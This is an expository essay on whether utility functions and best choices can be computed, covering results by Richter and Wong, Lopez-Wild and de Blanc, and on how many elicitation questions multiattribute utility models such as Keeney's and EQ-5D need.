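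### From computable preferences to computable utilities

Richter and Wong prove that a strict preference over these bundles is computable exactly when a computable utility function represents it. It is easy to show that a computable utility function makes the preference computable, since we can use the function's program to compute the utilities of both bundles more and more accurately until one is clearly higher.

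The other direction takes more work, because the usual proofs test for indifference. Richter and Wong use only strict preferences. Leaving aside a shopper who is indifferent between everything, their method goes like this:

1. A program searches through the bundles with fractional quantities and builds an endless list of reference bundles. It chooses them so that no two are tied, none is best or worst, and whenever the shopper prefers one bundle to another, some reference bundle comes between them.
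2. It gives each reference bundle a fraction between 0 and 1, with better bundles getting higher fractions, in such a way that it eventually uses every fraction.
3. To find the utility of a new bundle, it compares that bundle with all the reference bundles in parallel. Each reference bundle that turns out to be better gives an upper limit on the utility, and each one that turns out to be worse gives a lower limit.
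4. It stops when the two limits are as close together as the user asked.

Suppose the new bundle is better than the reference bundle at 1/2 and worse than the one at 3/4. Its utility is then between 0.5 and 0.75. If it ties with the reference bundle at 5/8, that comparison will never finish. But the comparisons with the reference bundles at 0.62 and 0.63 will finish, and they narrow the utility to a range of 0.01. No two reference bundles are tied, so at most one comparison can run forever.

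The resulting utilities are only ordinal, since a different list of reference bundles would give different numbers.

Richter and Wong also consider what a researcher could learn from a shopper's purchases. Suppose the shopper always spends her whole income, and the researcher records what she buys at finitely many combinations of prices and income. Buying one bundle when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. If these revealed preferences never form a circle, some computable utility function makes each purchase the best she could have afforded. So the researcher can never prove from a finite record of consistent purchases that her utility function is uncomputable. But Richter and Wong also describe an infinite, computable pattern of purchases that has no circles and that no computable utility function can explain.

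### When the best option has no algorithm

Even if we can compute the utility of every option, we may not be able to compute the best one. Richter and Wong cite examples of this that the logician Georg Kreisel published in 1958. One way to construct such an example is to give every computable option a small penalty.

Suppose a shopper can buy any amount of cheese up to one kilo. We run all possible programs in parallel. Once the nth program has printed a close enough approximation to a number, we enclose the number in an interval of length 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ around the approximation. These intervals cover every computable amount, but their lengths add up to at most ½. They therefore leave at least half of the range from 0 to 1 uncovered, and no amount in the uncovered part is computable.

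We then give every amount a utility of 1 and, for each interval, subtract a dip that is deepest in the middle of the interval and disappears at its edges. If the mth dip is never deeper than 2⁻ᵐ, a program can compute the utility of any amount by subtracting enough dips, because the remaining ones make almost no difference. Every uncovered amount has a utility of 1, and every computable amount has less. The uncovered amounts are therefore the best ones, and no program can compute any of them.

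The shopper loses very little because of this. A program can't find her a best amount, but it can find one with a utility as close to 1 as she likes, such as above 0.999999.

The dips cause the trouble because an amount between two good amounts can be worse than both. Economists often assume that this never happens. They call a utility function quasiconcave if, for any bundles x and y and any λ between 0 and 1,

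u(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ min{u(x), u(y)}.

A utility function is quasiconcave if any mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. Richter and Wong prove that a shopper with a computable, quasiconcave utility function has a computable best bundle at any computable prices and income.

To see why, suppose first that two different amounts of cheese are both best. Every amount between them is then also best, and some of those amounts are simple fractions, which a program can print. With several goods, one can fix the quantity of one good at a suitable fraction and repeat the argument for the others. Now suppose there is only one best bundle. The bundles that are almost as good all lie close to it, and quasiconcavity lets a program work out how close by testing finitely many bundles. The program can therefore print the best bundle to any desired accuracy.

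This argument shows that a program exists for each budget, but not which of the two cases applies. If the shopper always has exactly one best bundle, Richter and Wong prove that a single program can compute what she should buy for any prices and income.

Quasiconcavity is a reasonable assumption about rice and oil, but less so for someone who would enjoy a year in Rome or a year in Oslo and would hate to split the year between them. She probably still has a computable best option. Older theorems, which Richter and Wong mention, guarantee that a best option is computable if it is isolated from any other best options and the utility function varies in a sufficiently controlled way. The cheese example falls outside these theorems only because it has infinitely many dips.

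### Computing cardinal utilities from lotteries

The original von Neumann–Morgenstern proof shows that there is a probability at which the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and her lottery, but not that a program can find it. A program that can only confirm strict preferences could never verify that it had reached that probability.

Lopez-Wild (2024) solves this problem in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, a paper that also appeared in the journal *Synthese*. The theorem allows infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible sum of money, and lotteries with infinitely many prizes. It makes three main assumptions:

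- A countable list of simple outcomes can approximate every outcome, and a program can compute the distance between any two of them. For sums of money, the simple outcomes could be the fractions.
- The person's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and computable. For any simple lottery, meaning one with finitely many simple outcomes and fractional probabilities, one program can list everything she strictly prefers to it and another can list everything she likes strictly less.
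- Her preferences satisfy independence and a version of the continuity axiom that prevents any lottery from being infinitely better or worse than another.

Under these assumptions, a computable utility function represents her preferences by its expected value.

To compute the utility function, Lopez-Wild starts with two simple lotteries, R and S, where the agent prefers S, and sets the utility of R at 0 and that of S at 1. A lottery that gives S with probability q and otherwise R must have a utility of q. Any lottery the agent prefers to this one has a utility above q, and any she likes less has a utility below q. If R is a trip to Amsterdam and S a trip to Cardiff, a program can place the utility of a trip to Bangkok between 0.74 and 0.76 by confirming that the agent prefers Bangkok to a 0.74 chance of Cardiff, and a 0.76 chance of Cardiff to Bangkok, without ever having to confirm that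 she is indifferent at 0.75.

Some outcomes may be better than S or worse than R. To check whether a lottery D has a utility above 2, the program compares S with an even chance of D or R. The mixture has half of D's utility, so the person prefers it to S exactly when D's utility is above 2. To check whether D's utility is below −1, the program compares R with an even chance of D or S.

Lopez-Wild's method also works if the preferences aren't computable, provided the program can get answers about them from an outside source, which computer scientists call an oracle. If a person answered every question about her preferences correctly, however many were asked, a researcher could therefore compute her utility function to any accuracy, even if no program could have predicted her answers.

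The classical theorem also has a converse, that preferences given by a utility function satisfy the axioms. Lopez-Wild proves only part of the computable version, that a computable utility function produces preferences that meet the assumptions if the space of outcomes is computably compact. In such a space, whenever an endless list of regions covers the whole space, a program can find a finite part of the list that already covers it. The numbers from 0 to 1 have this property, but the entire number line doesn't. A program can also find the highest and lowest utilities on such a space, and these bounds limit how much a very unlikely outcome can change an expected value. Whether the theorem needs this condition is still an open question.

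### Results that seem to disagree

Lewis (1981), in *Recursive Rational Choice*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The report builds on Kramer's 1974 result that a machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot correctly pick the better of two options for every pair from an infinite set. Roughly, the machine would have to store the first option while reading the second, and there are more options than it has ways to store them. This argument doesn't apply to Turing machines, because they have unlimited tape.

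Lewis claimed that there is also a limit on computing choice functions, which take a menu of options and return the best ones. Lewis considered options that approximate points in a continuous space, and menus for which a program can decide whether any given option is included. According to the main theorem, if a non-trivial choice function covers a suitable infinite family of such menus, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a given choice is the right one for a given menu.

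This wouldn't contradict the existence of a computable utility function, because Lewis assumes that a computable function already ranks the options. The claim concerns finding the best option on a menu, which can be hard for reasons unrelated to the person's preferences. Suppose a café's menu always includes tea, and includes cake number t if program Z halts at exactly step t. We can check whether cake t is available by running Z for t steps. A customer who prefers any cake to tea should order tea only if Z never halts, so no algorithm can order correctly from every menu of this kind, even though each has at most two items.

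The prices and income of Richter and Wong's shopper describe exactly what she can afford, much as a finite list would describe the café customer's options. Together with quasiconcavity, this is why the shopper's best bundle can be computable when the best item on the café's menu isn't.

Lewis's own example is less convincing. The menus are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the chooser prefers larger numbers. Lewis concludes that no algorithm can compute this choice function. But a short program can read the numbers from 1 to n and print n, so the conclusion seems wrong in the ordinary sense of "computable". That makes relying on the general theorem risky. Lewis also warned readers not to infer that computable rational choice functions don't exist.

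The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that continuous preferences over ordinary bundles of goods have a utility function. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) gives a counterexample for a setting in which everything has to be computable. This also appears to conflict with Richter and Wong's proof that every preference of their kind has a computable utility function. Given that proof, the counterexample must involve either a different set of options or preferences that are not computable in Richter and Wong's sense.

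Continuous preferences don't guarantee a computable utility function. Suppose someone's ideal room temperature is 20 + h degrees, where h is the uncomputable number from the halting problem, and she prefers temperatures closer to the ideal. Her preferences are continuous, and minus the distance from her ideal is a utility function for them. But for any positive q, she prefers 20 + q degrees to 20 degrees exactly when q is less than 2h. If a program could compute a utility function for her, we could use it to compare these temperatures for different values of q and so compute h, which is impossible.

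Lopez-Wild's method could still compute her utilities by using her as an oracle, provided she also had suitable preferences over lotteries. In practice, nobody could distinguish her from a person whose ideal temperature was a nearby fraction, and a thermostat set to that fraction would suit her just as well.

### Unlimited utilities

A program that computes the utility of every outcome may still be useless for making decisions if the expected utilities don't exist. Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of a prize with utility 2, a 1/4 chance of one with utility 4, a 1/8 chance of one with utility 8, and so on forever. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. The assumptions of Lopez-Wild's theorem cover every possible lottery, which forces utility to have an upper and a lower limit, so lotteries like this one can't occur.

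*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2018) shows that it is difficult to keep unlimited utilities, even with only realistic lotteries, for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about the world. The agent acts and receives perceptions over endless steps, and its utility depends on the whole sequence of perceptions. The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower limit that a program can calculate from the environment's description. For example, it might give the nth program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed probabilities of this general kind in 1964.

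De Blanc proves that if an agent's utility is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, the expected utility is always undefined.

The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. B(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often, because programs can be written to beat any given computable function. For each program that prints a number, de Blanc constructs an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and then provides at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments can shrink only at a computable rate. Utility times probability is therefore at least 1 infinitely often, so the sum never converges to a finite value.

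Suppose the agent wants the number on a screen to be as high as possible. Some very unlikely environments display enormous numbers whether it chooses tea or coffee, which makes the expected utility of both choices infinite or undefined. The agent can't use expected utility to choose between tea and coffee, even though it could compute the utility of any number on the screen.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result. The agent could ignore some computable environments, but it would need a reason to assign them zero probability. Its utility could also depend on something other than its perceptions. De Blanc finds the assumption that it depends only on perceptions the most questionable, and compares it to caring about one's perception of friends and family rather than the people themselves. But dropping that assumption doesn't guarantee finite expected utilities, and the argument might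 extend to some other kinds of utility function.

Another option is to use an uncomputable utility function. For example, the utility of a sequence of perceptions could be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite because an environment needs a long description to produce a complex sequence, and long descriptions get low probabilities. However, the agent has no general method for computing its utilities.

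Definitions that refer to the shortest program can be less practical than they look. For example, one could define a person's utility function as the one in the shortest program that reproduces all her choices. The definition is precise, but no algorithm can find that program for every record of choices. Such an algorithm would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running and might yet print the right answer.

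De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be to put a limit on utility. This guarantees finite expected utilities, but it can have unattractive consequences. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches 1. Saving the first life adds about 0.001. If we have already saved a million people, saving a million more adds only about 0.0005, half as much as the first life. If we replace the 1,000 with a larger number, the same problem arises at larger numbers of lives, and no computation can determine which number to use.

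### Utilities without complete histories

A utility function over endless histories can be impossible to compute even when utilities are bounded. Suppose someone's utility is 1 if humanity ever eradicates malaria and 0 if it never does. A program can read only a finite part of a history before it stops. If it finds that malaria has been eradicated, it can print 1. But if malaria is still present after a thousand years, the utility could be either 0 or 1, and reading another thousand years might not settle which. So no program computes this function for every history. Rules that combine the utilities of infinitely many people can be uncomputable for the same reason.

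She can presumably still make decisions about malaria. If one programme gives eradication a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.6, she prefers the first. For this she needs a utility for the proposition that malaria will one day disappear and another for the proposition that it won't. She doesn't need to examine a complete history of the world.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in the 1960s that gives utilities to propositions in this way. If A and B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

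V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose she gives eradication by 2050 a utility of 1 and a probability of 0.2, and later eradication a utility of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6. Eradication at any time then has a utility of (0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9)/0.8, or 0.925. A lookup table can hold these numbers, and she can add detail when a decision requires it. But she still has to find the probabilities, including the probability that malaria never disappears, an outcome that no finite amount of observation could confirm.

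## How many numbers must be asked for

The traveller had to answer only one question to complete her utility function, and her answer put Bangkok at 0.75. For N outcomes, the von Neumann–Morgenstern recipe needs N − 2 such numbers, and only she can supply them. Decision analysts call asking for these numbers elicitation. Elicitation is easy for three holidays, but it would take far too long for anything like a whole life, unless we can work out most of the numbers from a few of them.

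### A thousand outcomes

The recipe starts with a list of every outcome. Even this step fails for a whole life, because people leave out outcomes they haven't thought of, and one of those might be the best available. An easier case is one in which somebody has already listed 1,000 outcomes.

Having the respondent rank all 1,000 outcomes before asking her about lotteries, which seems a natural way to start, may take at least log₂(1,000!) comparisons, or about 8,530. The outcomes can come in 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 different orders, and in the worst case a yes-or-no answer rules out no more than half of the orders that remain. Programmers often describe the number of comparisons needed for sorting as "N log N", but using a base-10 logarithm gives 3,000, which is much too low.

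The recipe requires only the best and worst outcomes, not a full ranking. She can compare the outcomes in 500 pairs, then find the best of the 500 winners in 499 comparisons and the worst of the 500 losers in another 499, for a total of 1,498 comparisons.

She then answers the traveller's kind of question, which analysts call a standard gamble, for each of the other 998 outcomes. Her utility for an outcome is the chance p of the best one that makes her indifferent between the gamble and getting that outcome for certain. It is easy to use the chance of the *worst* outcome by mistake. If she is indifferent when that chance is 45%, the utility is 0.55, not 0.45.

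If the interviewer starts at p = ½ and always halves the remaining range, seven answers narrow an outcome's utility to a range of width 1/128. For 998 outcomes, that takes 6,986 questions. Finding the best and worst outcomes brings the total to 8,484, slightly fewer than she might need just to rank the list. The same answers also rank the outcomes, except those whose utilities are almost equal.

Even at ten seconds a question, she would need just under twenty-four hours, and these questions take longer than that. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a typical medical example. The patient imagines living with a certain condition and is asked whether they would take a pill that would cure it with probability p and otherwise cause a painless death. People find such questions hard. They need training beforehand, and many still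 give inconsistent answers.

Their answers are also least reliable near the point of indifference, where the later questions fall. The final number depends too on how the interviewer varies p, for example by lowering it in small steps or by alternating between high and low values. The seventh question, which might separate 0.55 from 0.56, is probably not worth asking.

### Outcomes with several attributes

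The list of possible outcomes grows quickly when each outcome has several parts. Suppose a job has ten attributes, such as pay, hours and commute, and each attribute has three levels. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible jobs. Setting the utility of the worst job to 0 and the best to 1 leaves 59,047 utilities to ask for. If each took seven ten-second questions, the interview would last 143 eight-hour days.

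Analysts avoid this by assuming that the utility function has a simple form. The simplest is an additively separable function, which is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute:

u(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₀(x₁₀)

If the worst level counts as 0, each of the 10 attributes needs two numbers, one for the middle level and one for the best. That makes 20, and choosing the unit fixes one of them, leaving 19. If pairs of attributes can also interact, each of the 45 pairs needs a term with four more numbers, which brings the total to 199.

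| Assumption about her preferences | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| None | 59,047 |
| Attributes interact only in pairs | 199 |
| Multiplicative form (explained below) | 20 |
| Additively separable | 19 |

Nineteen numbers take about 22 minutes at the same rate. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only justify averaging values over probabilities, not adding up the values of an outcome's parts. An even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff is worth 0.875 to the traveller, the average of 0.75 and 1. A holiday in both cities needn't be worth 1.75, since she might hate the extra flight.

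Each saving needs its own condition on her preferences. The decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the main ones in a textbook of 1976:

- *Preferential independence.* A pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the levels of the other attributes make no difference to how she trades off the two. An interviewer can ask how much pay she would give up for a shorter commute in a job with long hours, and then repeat the question for a job with short hours.
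- *Utility independence.* An attribute is utility independent of the rest if her preferences between gambles on that attribute alone don't depend on where the others stand.
- *Additive independence.* Her preferences between gambles depend only on the probabilities for each attribute taken separately, and not on which levels occur together.

Additive independence is the strongest of the three, and it holds exactly when her utility function is additive. An interviewer can test it for two attributes by offering her a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives her either a well-paid job with a short commute or a badly paid job with a long one. The second gives her either a well-paid job with a long commute or a badly paid job with a short one. Both tosses give her an even chance of good pay and an even chance of a short commute, so she must be indifferent between them if additive independence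 holds. If she prefers the second toss because it guarantees at least one good thing, no additive function fits her preferences.

Even preferential independence can fail. Someone who drinks white wine with fish and red wine with beef can't rank the wines until she knows the meal. Utility independence fails for length of life and state of health if some states are worse than death, because a person wants more years in good health but fewer in those states.

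### Fire engines and ladder trucks

New York's fire department normally sent three engines and two ladder trucks to an alarm, and wanted to know how much a minute of delay mattered. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney 1975) reports that analysts assessed the utility function of one of its deputy chiefs to find out. An outcome consists of the five vehicles' arrival times. If each time is a whole number of minutes from 0 to 20, there are over four million outcomes.

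Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* describes the assessment step by step, starting with a test for utility independence. The interviewer asks what fixed time for the first ladder truck would be as good as an even chance of one minute or five, if the second truck takes six minutes. The interviewer then repeats the question with the second truck at eight minutes. If the answer changes, utility independence fails.

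If it holds, the interviewer can assess each truck's curve separately. For the first ladder truck, the chief judged an even chance of waiting one minute or seven to be as bad as a certain wait of 4.5 minutes. The average wait in the gamble is four minutes, so the chief would accept an extra half-minute to avoid the risk. Because the general shape of the curve was already known, this one answer was enough to determine the exact curve.

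Two more questions determine how the trucks compare. Suppose the first truck arrives after three minutes and the second after eight. If the first took four minutes instead, when would the second have to arrive to make up for it? The answer was after 5.7 minutes. A similar question gave a second equation, and the two together gave the ladder trucks' joint utility:

u(ladders) = 0.66u₁ + 0.19u₂ − 0.15u₁u₂

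Here u₁ and u₂ run from 0 for an immediate arrival to −1 for a wait of twenty minutes. The last term shows that the trucks can partly substitute for each other. A twenty-minute wait for the second truck lowers utility by 0.19 if the first arrives immediately, and by 0.34 if the first also takes twenty minutes.

The interaction between ladders and engines is much stronger. On a scale from 0 to −1, the worst delay for all the ladder trucks lowers utility by 0.24 if the engines arrive immediately, and the worst delay for all the engines lowers it by 0.16 if the ladders arrive immediately. If everything is late, utility is −1. An even chance of everything arriving immediately or everything arriving late is therefore worth −0.5, while an even chance of only the ladders or only the engines being late is worth −0.2. An additive function would have to treat these gambles as equally good. The full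 function avoids this mistake with fewer than twenty numbers, almost as few as an additive function would need.

### Forms between the general and the additive

The multiplicative form also allows attributes to interact. Keeney gives conditions for it that an interviewer can actually check. For the ten-attribute job, choose one attribute, such as pay. Suppose pay together with each other attribute is preferentially independent of the rest, and pay alone is utility independent of the rest. That makes ten conditions, and none of them requires her to consider changes in more than two attributes at once. Her utility function must then be either additive or multiplicative:

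1 + k·u(x) = (1 + k·k₁u₁(x₁)) × (1 + k·k₂u₂(x₂)) × … × (1 + k·k₁₀u₁₀(x₁₀))

Each uᵢ runs from 0 to 1, so only the utility of its middle level is unknown. Each kᵢ is the utility of a job with the best level of attribute i and the worst level of everything else. The kᵢ determine k, because u must be 1 when every attribute is at its best. The middle-level utilities and the kᵢ are therefore the only free numbers, twenty in all. If the kᵢ add up to 1, the function is additive and has nineteen. Since the multiplicative form needs only one more number, there is little reason to assume additivity just to save questions.

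Its weakness is that a single number, k, describes every interaction between attributes. If k is positive, all the attributes reinforce each other, and if it is negative, they all partly replace each other. One value of k can't represent someone for whom a short commute makes up for long hours but good colleagues matter more in an interesting job.

A function with a separate term for each pair of attributes can represent her preferences. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) uses such functions, which add up terms for small groups of attributes. It cites the mathematician Peter Fishburn's result that the groups are sufficient exactly when she is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probability to every combination of values within each group.

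A trip that requires a passport, a visa and a ticket violates this condition for pairs. Suppose one gamble gives her either none of the documents or exactly two, and another gives her either exactly one or all three. Each gamble has four possible outcomes, all equally likely. For any two documents, each gamble gives her both, neither, only the first or only the second with probability ¼ each. A function built from pairs must therefore treat the gambles as equal, even though only the second gives her any chance of travelling, with probability ¼.

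*Reasoning About Preference Models* (Wellman, 1985) describes a program that works out which form of utility function is justified. Its user can state, for example, that more of an attribute is always better, or that preferences over some attributes don't depend on the others, and the program then applies theorems like Keeney's. Wellman preferred to start with such statements because almost any number people give for their preferences is "uncomfortably precise".

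An interviewer can't test an independence condition at every level of every attribute, so analysts test a few levels and assume the condition holds at the others. Keeney thinks the resulting utility function may be a good approximation even when the conditions don't hold exactly, and describes a test of how well such functions work. Twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings from the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the fuel left. After assessing each pilot's function, the researchers had him choose one landing from each of forty pairs and compared his choices with those the function predicted. They called the results satisfactory, which is encouraging but hard to interpret without a rate of agreement.

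Respondents don't seem to need mathematical training. For his doctoral work, Keeney assessed the utility function of a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to balance shortages against blood that passed its legal time limit. She had a liberal arts degree, and the assessment went smoothly. Keeney came to suspect that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

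### Answers that contradict each other

All these counts assume that each answer is correct. In practice, analysts often treat an answer as a noisy reading of the respondent's utilities. On this view, each outcome has a true utility, but what she perceives at any moment is that utility plus a random error. If she compares A with B, she is more likely to choose the better one the further apart they are. A common formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model:

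P(she chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If she chooses tea over coffee three times out of four, the gap between their utilities is ln 3, or about 1.1. If she also chooses coffee over cocoa three times out of four, the gap between tea and cocoa is about 2.2, and the model predicts that she will choose tea over cocoa nine times out of ten. If she chooses tea over cocoa only half the time, the model doesn't fit her choices.

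To fit the model to a record of choices, a program looks for the utilities that make those choices most probable. This is the same as minimising

Σ log(1 + e^(u(rejected) − u(chosen)))

over all her answers. An answer adds little to the sum if the two outcomes are close, and a lot if it contradicts a large gap. The sum has no false minimum for a program to get stuck in, so fitting the model is easy even for thousands of outcomes. But if one outcome wins every comparison, the fit improves for ever as its utility rises, so analysts have to add a penalty for extreme values.

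The model's unit of utility is the size of the person's errors. If she became more careful without changing her preferences, the estimated gaps in utility between drinks would grow. If she never made a mistake, her choices would reveal only the order of the drinks.

One could instead look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers, which requires no model of errors. Nobody has found a fast method for doing this. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

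To see why it is so hard, consider a museum that wants to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. This is a well-known NP-hard problem, and we can turn it into a ranking problem:

1. For each junction J, invent two outcomes, J₁ and J₂, and suppose the respondent chose J₁ over J₂.
2. For each corridor between junctions J and K, suppose she also chose J₂ over K₁, and K₂ over J₁.
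3. Every corridor now produces a circle: J₁ over J₂, J₂ over K₁, K₁ over K₂, and K₂ over J₁. Any ranking has to contradict at least one answer in each circle.
4. Contradicting "J₁ over J₂" breaks the circles for all of J's corridors at once, just as a guard at J covers all of them.

The smallest number of contradicted answers therefore equals the smallest number of guards, so a fast method for finding the ranking would also solve the museum's problem quickly. The ranking problem remains NP-hard even if the respondent has compared every pair of outcomes exactly once.

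The Hodge decomposition deals with circles differently. It needs a number s(A, B) for how strongly she prefers A to B, which can simply be 1 for every answer. It then finds the utilities that minimise

Σ (u(A) − u(B) − s(A, B))²

over all the comparisons. This only requires solving a set of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly. Whatever the utilities don't explain consists entirely of preferences that run in circles. If that remainder is large, no utility function describes her answers well.

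Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, each with strength 1. The Hodge decomposition assigns the three drinks equal utility and classifies all these preferences as circular. A ranking with the fewest contradictions would match two of the person's answers, but which answer it contradicted would be arbitrary.

Now suppose she prefers cocoa to tea with strength 4. The decomposition gives tea −1, coffee 0 and cocoa 1, which contradicts two of her three answers. Ranking cocoa first, tea second and coffee third would contradict only one. The decomposition makes more sense if her weak preferences are likely to be mistakes, and the other ranking makes more sense if she stands by each of them. We can't tell which is true from her answers alone.

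### Health values

Health researchers use additive functions and noisy choices together on a large scale. EQ-5D is a questionnaire that describes a person's health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The EQ-5D-5L version has five levels for each dimension, so it can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 states. Setting full health to 1 and death to 0 leaves 3,124 free numbers. An additive function needs only 20, and one that also includes interactions between every pair of dimensions needs 180.

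EQ-5D-Y, a version for children and adolescents, has three levels for each dimension and 243 states. Slovenia was the first country to apply the standard procedure for valuing them. In an online survey, 1,276 adults each compared 15 pairs of states from a set of 150, imagining that the states applied to a ten-year-old. The comparisons show how much the dimensions matter relative to each other, but not where death belongs on the scale.

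Interviewers asked 210 adults to value ten health states each by time trade-off, a method that replaces the gamble with a choice between lengths of life. If someone is indifferent between two years in full health and ten years in a certain state, that state has a value of 0.2 for her. For a state worse than death, she might be indifferent between two years in full health and five years in full health followed by ten years in that state. Its value v then satisfies 2 = 5 + 10v, so v = −0.3. Both calculations assume that every year counts equally.

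The interviews gave the worst state of all a value of −0.691. The researchers then fitted an additive function, in which the worst level of each dimension subtracts a fixed amount from 1:

| Dimension | Loss at the worst level |
|---|---|
| Pain or discomfort | 0.463 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.380 |
| Usual activities | 0.322 |
| Mobility | 0.305 |
| Self-care | 0.221 |

With five more numbers for the middle levels, the function gives a value to all 243 states, although most of them never came up in an interview.

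We can check the sum against a state that the interviewees did value. For a child with the worst levels of mobility, pain and anxiety and no other problems, the sum gives 1 − 0.305 − 0.463 − 0.380 = −0.148, while the interviews gave −0.049. Both values imply that the state is slightly worse than death. The difference could mean that several severe problems together are less bad than the sum of their separate effects, but it could also be noise. The interviewees all came from one region and most were young, so the researchers weighted their answers to try to correct for this.

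### Stopping when the decision is clear

A person rarely needs her whole utility function to make one decision. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that the choice doesn't depend on the utility of outcomes that can't occur, and that even the answer to a relevant question may not improve the choice enough to be worth the effort of asking.

Chajewska and colleagues apply this idea to prenatal testing. Two tests can detect conditions such as Down's syndrome early in pregnancy, but both increase the risk of miscarriage. Doctors had often applied one utility function to every patient, which led them to recommend testing for all women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depends considerably on how a woman feels about having a child with Down's syndrome and about a miscarriage. But there are more than 70 possible outcomes, and even a utility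 function with additive structure has 27 parameters, which are a lot of numbers to ask a patient for.

Their program begins with a probability distribution over utility functions, which it can estimate from the answers of earlier patients. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It finds the strategy with the highest expected utility, using the average utility of each outcome under the current distribution.
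2. It estimates how much the patient would lose, on average, by following this strategy instead of the one that is best for her true utilities. If the loss is below a fixed threshold, it stops and recommends the strategy.
3. Otherwise it asks the standard-gamble question whose answer would improve the decision most on average, and updates the distribution.

A simple case shows which questions are useful to ask. Treatment A leads to an outcome whose utility u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Treatment B has a 70% chance of the best outcome and otherwise leads to the worst, so its expected utility is 0.7. The average value of u is 0.5, so if it asked nothing, the program would recommend B.

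Suppose it asks whether u is above 0.7. There is a 30% chance that the patient says yes, and A is then worth 0.85 on average. If she says no, she takes B. Her expected utility is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.745, a gain of 0.045. Asking whether u is above 0.5 would gain only 0.025. Once she has said whether u is above 0.7, the decision is clear, so there is no reason to find out whether u is 0.8 or 0.9.

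The best question was about the value at which the two treatments tie. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best question is always about such a tie if the utilities of different outcomes are statistically independent, so the program has only a finite number of questions to consider. The program looks only one question ahead, because comparing every possible sequence of questions would take too long.

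If the patient is unlike the people in the database, the program may assign too much confidence to its estimate of her utilities after only a few answers, and stop asking too early. The method of Boutilier and colleagues uses only an upper and a lower limit for each unknown number, so it doesn't need a database. It recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's maximum regret is the most she could lose by choosing it instead of the option that is best for her.

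For instance, a buyer's utility might be between 0.45 and 0.8 for one flat, between 0.5 and 0.6 for a second, and between 0 and 0.4 for a third. If she takes the first, she could lose at most 0.15, because the second might be worth 0.6 and the first only 0.45. If she takes the second, she could lose up to 0.3. So the program recommends the first, or asks another question if a possible loss of 0.15 is too high.

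One rule for choosing the question is to halve the widest range. Here that means asking about the third flat, although it can't be the best. Another rule is to ask only about the current recommendation and its strongest rival. For example, the buyer might be asked whether the first flat is worth more than 0.6. If so, the first flat is certainly the best, and if not, the buyer can take the second and lose at most 0.1. Boutilier and colleagues found that the second rule works much better in practice, although the first has the stronger theoretical guarantee. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, also use standard gambles to reduce maximum regret with as few questions as possible.

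Maximum regret can be too cautious, because it gives an extremely unlikely utility function as much influence as a plausible one. Both programs also leave most of the utility function unknown. If a fourth flat comes on the market, or a patient's test result creates a new choice, the programs may have to ask about outcomes that didn't affect the earlier decision.

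## Why choices alone do not settle the numbers

The programs that advised patients and flat-buyers left some utilities unknown because further questions weren't worth asking. Other numbers are not identified, which means they would stay unknown even if somebody asked every possible question.

### Errors and beliefs

The Bradley–Terry model of noisy answers, also called the logistic model, can include a noise scale σ for the size of a person's errors:

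P(she chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/σ))

She chooses A 73% of the time whether the utility difference and the noise scale are both 1 or both 2. Doubling all her utilities and errors together never changes a prediction.

For one person, this only means that the unit of utility is arbitrary. It matters more when we compare people. If Ann chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time and Ben does so 88% of the time, Ben may care twice as much as Ann about which drink he gets, or his errors may be half as large as hers.

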